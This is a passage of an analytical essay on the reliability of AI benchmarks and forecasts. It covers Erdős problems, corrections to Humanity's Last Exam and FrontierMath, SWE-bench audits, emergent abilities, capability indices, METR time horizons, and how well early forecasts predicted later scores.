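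Unsolved problems can't have leaked answers, at least at first. Lean also guards against wrong proofs, but neither Lean nor the budget can establish that a problem is still unsolved. In October 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems. It had actually found solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The new benchmark gives models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so in principle a model could again find a published solution to a problem listed as unsolved.

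One discovery could also count more than once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the 68 statements cover 65 problems. Three of the statements give different answers to the same question, which is how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Proving one of them would disprove the other two and earn 4.4 points, which is more than Astra's total score.

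By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may learn these solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave out every problem solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This is a sensible way to deal with exposed tasks without writing new ones, but the problems that AI finds easiest will be removed first, including the two that Astra solved in the official run. Astra's score on the remaining problems will then be zero, even though Astra itself will not have changed.

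### A revised exam and a revised index

Humanity's Last Exam shows how selecting questions for difficulty can let errors into a benchmark. Its makers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. If a question's writer supplies a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is accepted. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions.

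Outside researchers published HLE-Verified, a revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam, in February 2026. They confirmed or repaired about 1,800 of the 2,500 questions and set aside the rest as uncertain. Leading models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on average than on the original. Because the revision itself raised scores, comparing an old model's score on the original with a new model's score on HLE-Verified would overstate the new model's improvement.

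Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single Intelligence Index and makes a new version by replacing some of them. In version 5, of October 2026, about 60% of the index uses private or held-out material. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell in this version. Their developers may have concentrated on the public tests, or the new tests may demand abilities in which open-weight models are weaker. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing open and closed models on old and new tests of the same ability, as with Alder and Birch.

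### Who decides on a revision

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, competed on it, withdrew its support, recommended a successor and then withdrew that recommendation. When it withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, its GPT-5.2 was just below the record score. There is reason to suspect its motives, though it also published evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorized tasks, and withdrawing its recommendation of the successor meant admitting that its advice had been bad.

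A more serious concern is that in February OpenAI audited only tasks that its own model o3 tended to fail. Removing the faulty ones would help OpenAI's models most if other companies' models fail on different tasks. The choice also made overly lenient tests hard to find, because models usually pass them. Auditing a random sample avoids both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described such an audit the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. The writer used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and found that the most common fault was lenient tests. In one task, the program was supposed to let people register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the tests accepted only a program that contained a known bug.

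OpenAI could therefore have known about the trouble with Pro more than four months before its retraction. A reader of the post later checked the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The reader reported this to Pro's makers, who did not reply.

The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, noting that developers were doing the same. If independent organizations follow the developers' choice of test, developers decide how the public measures them, even without meaning to.

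FrontierMath has a different conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could also see 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1 of Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on them. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the hidden ones, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed the same pattern. This doesn't rule out some benefit from OpenAI's access, because the hidden problems may be easier.

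The growing use of AI in audits raises another problem. A model can easily flag a question when its own answer differs from the key, but it will probably miss an error that it shares. If reviewers then correct mostly what the model flagged, the new key will match that model's answers more often than it should, and models trained in similar ways will benefit too. Human review reduces this risk. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, engineers formed their own judgement before they looked at the machine's analysis, but they reviewed only tasks that the automatic filter had already selected.

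Stanford University (2025), reporting on research into faulty questions, warns that they can promote weaker models and penalize better ones, misleading the developers and funders who rely on the rankings. This is a good reason to have benchmarks checked by someone who doesn't compete on them, as Epoch AI has started to do. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews, which label tests as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. SWE-bench Verified is now labeled "Flawed". Epoch AI is not a complete outsider, because it builds benchmarks itself and OpenAI has paid for one of them. But it kept the old version of FrontierMath online and published the number of problems it had corrected and removed. Outsiders needed those counts to estimate how much of the June jump came from the corrections.

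## Whether a jump lies in the model or in the scale

Epoch AI's corrections raised FrontierMath scores without any change in the models. A sudden rise can also mislead on an unchanged test, because the scoring method can make a small gain in ability look large. Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023, before the first reasoning models, when the puzzling jumps came from making language models larger.

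### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected the early cases of such jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. If abilities arrive like this, researchers can't tell from flat scores that a jump is coming.

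Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they measured how much of each arithmetic answer was wrong, instead of scoring it all or nothing, GPT-3's results improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks look "emergent" by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

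A ten-step problem shows how this works. Suppose that one slip spoils the answer and that slips are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then solves the whole problem with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole problem right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Counted in steps, the second improvement is less than half the size of the first, but it adds about 55 points to the all-or-nothing score, compared with 32 for the first. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learned to catch half of its own errors, its all-or-nothing score would rise from 35% to 60%.

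Wei replied that for many tasks, people want the exact result. A nearly correct sum is of little use to them, so the jump is real for the user even if the underlying improvement was gradual. His 2022 paper had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look like emergence.

Later work gave each side some support. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even under scoring that changes smoothly, so scoring can't explain every jump. But other researchers predicted jumps. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate,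 which changes much more regularly than the rate itself. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller size. They used this to predict whether a model with up to four times as much training computation would succeed.

Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that GPT-3's arithmetic had begun to improve before the score could show it. A jump in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until somebody has tried a finer measure.

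ARC Prize marks whole grids as right or wrong, so its scoring could have exaggerated the jump on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Compounding errors across steps probably explain little of the jump, because most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps. If every task took two, accuracy per step would have been 22% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% for o1-preview and 87% for o3-preview. Even with ten steps, the error rate per step would have fallen from 16% for o1-preview to under 3% for o3-preview. The December gain is large under either assumption, although OpenAI's training on ARC tasks makes it harder to interpret.

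Partial credit for correct cells would not have been a better measure. In the row puzzle of yellow, red and blue cells, a model that wrongly reverses the row gets half the cells right without finding the rule. If ARC had been scored by cells, base models might have looked fairly competent, and the arrival of reasoning would have been harder to see.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Comparing many tests is another way to find out whether a jump belongs to a model or to one test's marking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this with a single formula:

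$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m* and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, both on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. The S-shaped function σ keeps every score between 0% and 100%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

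Here are three invented benchmarks and five models, each half a unit more capable than the last:

| Capability | Easy test (*D* = 2, α = 4) | Hard test (*D* = 3, α = 4) | Narrow test (*D* = 2, α = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 50% | 100% |

Progress is perfectly steady, but each test has at least one jump of 38 points or more. Someone who followed only the narrow test would report a breakthrough with the third model and another with the fourth.

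The formula can also compare models that have no test in common. A model that scores 88% on the easy test has a capability of 2.5, and one that scores 50% on the hard test has a capability of 3.0. This works only because other models have taken both tests, which fixes the difference in difficulty between the tests, as Alder and Birch did for two versions of one benchmark.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit used no information about dates or computing power. Since only differences on the scale matter, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to zero. The fit put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65, with the reasoning models at their high settings. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval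 of 0.45 to 0.67.

The method is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. If almost every model scores near zero on a test, the fit can't show whether the test is hard or impossible, and the researchers think it overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### What the scale shows about 2024

The paper includes a retrospective forecast, in which a straight line through the best models' capabilities up to the autumn of 2024 slightly underestimates those of the following year. Every model that set a new record after the October 2024 cutoff was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers think reasoning explains the shortfall. They chose the cutoff because it was about the worst possible date for the forecast. So even just before a new kind of model arrived, the old trend predicted general capability a year ahead fairly well, though it didn't show what would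 produce it.

The researchers also tested whether their scale can detect an acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had accelerated. On the real scores, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below the paper's threshold of two.

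Epoch AI uses the same method, on a different numerical scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date. It reports that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. The individual scores suggest that this acceleration is linked to reasoning models, even though April is five months before o1-preview. The record rose only from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 by the summer of 2024. It then rose to 135.9 with o1-preview and 142.3 with o1 in December.

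The early date may come from the way the line is fitted. Two straight lines that have to meet can't follow a sudden step, so the best fit may start the steeper line before the step occurs. A fitted bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

The 5.9-point jump with o1-preview equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had barely separated o1-preview from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The broad average therefore registered the first reasoning model more clearly than ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that ARC Prize credits with identifying its arrival. But nobody could have used the average this way at the time, because the method dates from 2025.

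### Why the index stayed near trend in 2026

The index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. In the last five months of that period, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7%.

Part of the contrast comes from the S-shaped curve. In percentage points, the rises on ARC-AGI-3 grew from 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 with Claude Opus 5 and 33 with Astra. The formula uses the odds of success, which are the score divided by its distance from 100%. If the score is treated as a simple success rate, its odds rose about 17-fold, then 5-fold, then 4-fold. On this scale the first gain was the largest, but few people noticed it because the score was still below 10%.

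But the curve can't explain everything. If general capability grew by 0.55 units a year, it grew by only about a quarter of a unit between March and September. The benchmark would need a slope of more than 20 for that growth to raise a score from 0.5% to 63%, much steeper than the narrow test's slope in the table. ARC-AGI-3 may well have a steep slope, since models tend either to work out a game or to fail it completely, and its squared efficiency score steepens the curve further. The alternative is that models improved much faster at such games than at other things.

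If the slope is steep, models with the same ECI should get similar scores on ARC-AGI-3, whoever made them. Their scores could differ widely if the companies have found something that helps specifically with unfamiliar games. The rising records alone can't show which explanation is right, because each new leader was probably more capable in general as well.

Averaging also hides a leap on any one test. If 39 of 40 benchmarks rise by two points and one rises by 62, their plain average rises by 3.5 points, which looks like only a good quarter's progress. The ECI can hide a leap even more thoroughly, because its fit also estimates each test's slope and can attribute the leap to a steep slope.

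Finding such cases requires comparing each score with the formula's prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham, analysing nearly the same data, found that a second number explains much of what a single capability score leaves out. He called this number "Claudiness" and described it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A shift confined to one kind of ability will therefore appear first, and perhaps only, in the gaps between actual and predicted scores.

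A high average may also be weak evidence of abilities that the component tests don't cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Anthropic's steeper line

A company's own models can improve faster than those in the public record. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR studied during an 11-week investigation in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models.

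It is debatable whether the line became steeper or jumped. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with the same rate of progress before and after, though someone looking only at public models could see one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI agent redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

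The last two readings disagree less than they seem to. METR's steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the old rate at about 15 points a year and dprkay's at about 25. After another year, the two forecasts would differ by only about four points. If there had instead been a single step with no change of rate, the models would then be about 14 points below METR's line.

This can coexist with an ECI near its trend for two reasons. First, the public index can't include a model until outsiders have tested it. Second, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. When a company moves from second place to first, its own scores rise faster than the record does. Outsiders have little chance of checking the internal part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October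 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Progress in hours of work

Index points have no obvious meaning, so METR uses a unit people already understand, human working time. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has models attempt each task several times. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

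METR fits an S-shaped curve like the Rosetta Stone one to each model's results, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty. Its formula, given by METR (2026) in a March post on modelling choices, is equivalent to this:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These are enough to work out the whole curve. At 27 minutes the success rate is 0.8, so (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, which gives:

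$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes:

$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1 + (480/289)^{0.585}} \approx 0.43$$

So the model should complete about 43% of such tasks, nearly as many as at its horizon of just under five hours. On the same curve, the success rate is 85% for 15-minute tasks and 26% for 30-hour tasks. The rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

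The shallow slope also shows that long tasks differ from short ones in more than their number of steps. If every minute of work carried the same risk of an error that ruins the task, as in a longer version of the ten-step problem, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5's was only 27 minutes. It evidently failed some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, while succeeding at some long ones.

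METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of 43% therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included. METR also warns that its testers had no prior familiarity with the tasks, like a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace five hours of that person's work.

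The Rosetta Stone scale agrees reasonably well with METR's. In a set of models measured on both scales, the Rosetta Stone capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The formula for converting capability to time horizon gives GPT-5 about three hours, which is between two values METR has published for the model.

### A new ruler and a different trend

METR published the second of those values after enlarging its task suite. In its January announcement of the new suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of the 50% horizons on both suites:

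| Model | Old suite | Suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Older models scored lower on the new suite than on the old one, and newer models scored higher, so progress looked faster. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. METR had also changed its testing software, but it attributes only a small part of the differences to that.

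Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that AI progress had sped up over the winter. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is only weakly reassuring because METR reused the old values for the earliest models. METR considers the new suite better overall but concedes that it measures a slightly different quantity. That seems right, since no set of tasks is uniquely correct and any trend in horizons depends on the set used.

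METR then found a mistake in its own analysis. A penalty in the fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow, so the strongest models' curves crossed 50% at longer tasks than they should have. The correction of 3 March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The old values for Opus 4.5 predate this correction, so the 43% calculated from them is probably a little high.

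METR's March post also shows that, near the end of the scale, better performance can lower the estimated horizon. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened its curve, and there were too few long tasks to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crossed 50% later.

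A handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon just as much. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

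### Are equal multiples equal gains?

On a chart of doublings, growth from three minutes to 30 looks the same as growth from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating from data how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range, so the first tenfold step is much easier than the second.

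On the new suite, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of an hour. The leading models crossed the easy, flat part of the scale in the same months that reasoning models arrived. Some of the rapid doubling since 2024 may come from that flat part, though Fithian's result doesn't show how much.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because if every human time is too high by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. His findings and Fithian's can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because he analysed errors in the human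 times and Fithian analysed how those times relate to difficulty for AI.

ErnestScribbler also describes a possible error that he couldn't test for. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they should, and recent models' horizons would be too low compared with earlier ones. Progress would then have been faster than the chart suggests.

### The end of the scale and the next suite

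Within months, METR's suite reached the limit of what it could measure reliably. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called suite 1.1 nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR can say that Mythos is beyond the reliable range, but not by how much, so the chart can't show whether progress accelerated that spring.

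Some people have filled the gap by converting index scores into horizons. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam reports one such estimate, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He objects that data from the companies' own work show much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments for unclear requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The converted horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

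Naam's comparison mixes different kinds of time. He cites one estimate that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. That could explain most of the gap, but would still leave a factor of three or four. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the rest, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking. His figures are a good reason not to read a converted horizon as a description of what an AI company's agents can do unsupervised, but they don't show that the trend on METR's own tasks is wrong.

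METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks than the earlier suite had, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

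That result can't show whether models are getting closer to producing a useful design, because there were none to count. METR's researchers also scored the designs they rejected, and those scores might show whether models are improving.

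## How well early scores and experts have predicted later progress

People often extend METR's chart or Epoch AI's index to predict AI progress. Whether that works depends on what they want to predict: the score next year's best model will get on an existing test, a model's score on a test that nobody has run yet, or the kind of method that will come after the current one. Forecasts of scores on existing tests have the longest record, and forecasts of a new method are the hardest to check.

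### Predicting one score from others

The usual way to predict a language model's performance is a scaling law. A developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes, measures how its errors fall as training compute grows, and extends the trend to larger amounts of compute. Outsiders can seldom afford to do this. They also can't fit a single trend to different developers' models, because some companies get better models than others from the same amount of compute.

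Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way around both problems. They collected the scores of 77 published models on eight common benchmarks and looked for a few numbers that would summarize them. A single number, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. With one number instead of three, their method is:

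$$\text{capability} \approx \theta_f \log(\text{training compute}) + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta \times \text{capability} + \alpha)$$

Here *f* is a family of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and each family has its own θ and ν. The values of β and α depend on the test whose score we want to predict, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Rosetta Stone formula. Two families may need very different amounts of compute to reach the same capability, but the second equation predicts the same score for both at that capability.

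To test this, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 smaller models and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were good, and much better than those based on compute alone, even where the smaller models did only slightly better than chance. In May 2024 they also published their formulas in advance, and they report that the predictions held for 20 models that came out by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B. This was a fair test because the predictions could have failed, but it did not include o1-preview, which OpenAI released less than two weeks after it ended.

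They also claim to have predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models. That claim rests on three predictions, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2. Programming scores carried a lot of weight in predicting how well a model would do as an agent, which was a useful clue in 2024 about where agents would first succeed.

The formula can't predict anything about a new family of models until someone has run those models on the ordinary benchmarks. It can save the cost of an expensive test, but it can't predict how good next year's models will be.

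### Six ways to put a date on a score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used six methods to predict the best benchmark score at a given date. Each method started from either a model's training compute or its release date. It then predicted the score directly, or first estimated the model's general capability, as either PC-1 or Elo, and converted that into a score. PC-1 is the single number that summarizes most benchmark results in Ruan and colleagues' work. Elo is a chess-style rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

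They tried all six on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points (root mean square):

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
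|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting PC-1 from release date, and then the score from PC-1, worked best, probably for several reasons. Training compute leaves out improvements in training methods, while the best models at a later date benefit from both more compute and better methods. PC-1 also predicts individual models' scores well, with a typical error of 6.8 points across all models when the researchers used actual PC-1 values. They could also use every model to fit the curve from PC-1 to score, whereas a direct forecast of the record score can use only the few models that set a record.

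The ranking is uncertain because there were few record-setting models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be due to chance, and a method that works two months ahead may not work a year ahead. An intermediate step doesn't always help, since going from compute through Elo gave the worst result.

The researchers based their actual forecasts on release date and Elo, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating but some lacked the necessary benchmark scores. They forecast scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

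Starting scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' own simple scaffold, which gave it a command line, Python and a file editor, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The researchers therefore made a simple forecast using only results from their own scaffold, and a strong forecast that also used the best published results.

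### A formula and a crowd on the same tests

That winter, a survey asked people to forecast some of the same scores. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe its design. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on the website AI Digest and had 421 respondents. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the best scores at the end of 2025. The formula's forecasts are for January 2026, so the two are close enough to put side by side:

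| Benchmark | Formula, simple scaffold | Formula, strong scaffold | AI Digest median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | none | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | none | none | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

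The last column shows the best results anyone reported, so it is a fair test of only the strong forecasts. The strong forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Errors of this size are not surprising, since the method was typically off by 9.5 points over much shorter periods. Testing the simple forecast of 54% would require running the researchers' own scaffold on a model from the end of 2025.

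The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. It was based on METR's results, and METR had made little effort to get the best out of each model. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers five of the seven tasks, so the forecast and the score may reflect rather different conditions. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result falls inside that interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

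The crowd and the formula did about equally well on the two tests that both forecast from strong scaffolds, and they erred in the same direction. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to hold back high scores because these would suggest that a model was dangerous, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do. The crowd was much closer on RE-Bench, though some respondents evidently answered without much thought, since they predicted scores above the maximum that the survey's notes implied.

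Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result, though only about a third gave valid ranges. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench contained the result, as did 70% of those for Cybench, so these respondents judged their own uncertainty reasonably well.

The forecasters predicted AI revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. They underestimated demand even though most of them expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a new survey from the same organizers, which will make it possible to check whether the crowd can repeat its performance on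 benchmarks.

### When a faulty test decides who was right

Two of the five results in the table depend on tests that were later found to have many faults. The curve in Pimpale and colleagues' formula for SWE-bench Verified levels off at 100%. But if all the tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty were impossible, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The formula predicted 87% and the crowd 88%, which no solver could then have reached without already knowing some of the answers. Epoch AI doubted that faults had held scores down, citing estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed and noting that 87% of the tasks had each been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's audit found more faults than that. It also found that models had memorized some of the answers, which could explain how they solved tasks that should have been impossible. The formula predicted a score of 90%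 around March 2026, but in late February the record was still 80.9%.

The crowd's forecast for FrontierMath was less than a percentage point off the published score, apparently its most accurate forecast, but models were probably much better at the mathematics than that score suggested. Errors affected 42% of the problems, which Epoch AI did not correct or remove until 2026. If all the problems the best model solved were among the other 58%, it had solved about 70% of the problems without errors.

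This also changes how to judge one forecast that seemed far too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the score to be clearly above 50%, and in hindsight he still thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time. He attributed his miss to relying too much on the problems' difficulty labels and overreacting to o3. His forecast may have been closer than the crowd's to the models' true ability, and scored worse because of errors in the answer key.

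### The surprises of 2022

Earlier forecasts were mostly too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt started a prize contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

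Their forecast for 2025 on MATH had been just over 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, but models reached that score three years early. He also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, for a separate forecast for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

Some forecasts were too low, but progress was somewhat slower than expected on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

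The size of the forecast error on MATH depends heavily on when Google published one result. Google reported the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts were due to be checked. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Forecasters who were asked for a score on a fixed day also had to guess whether a jump would come before or after that day.

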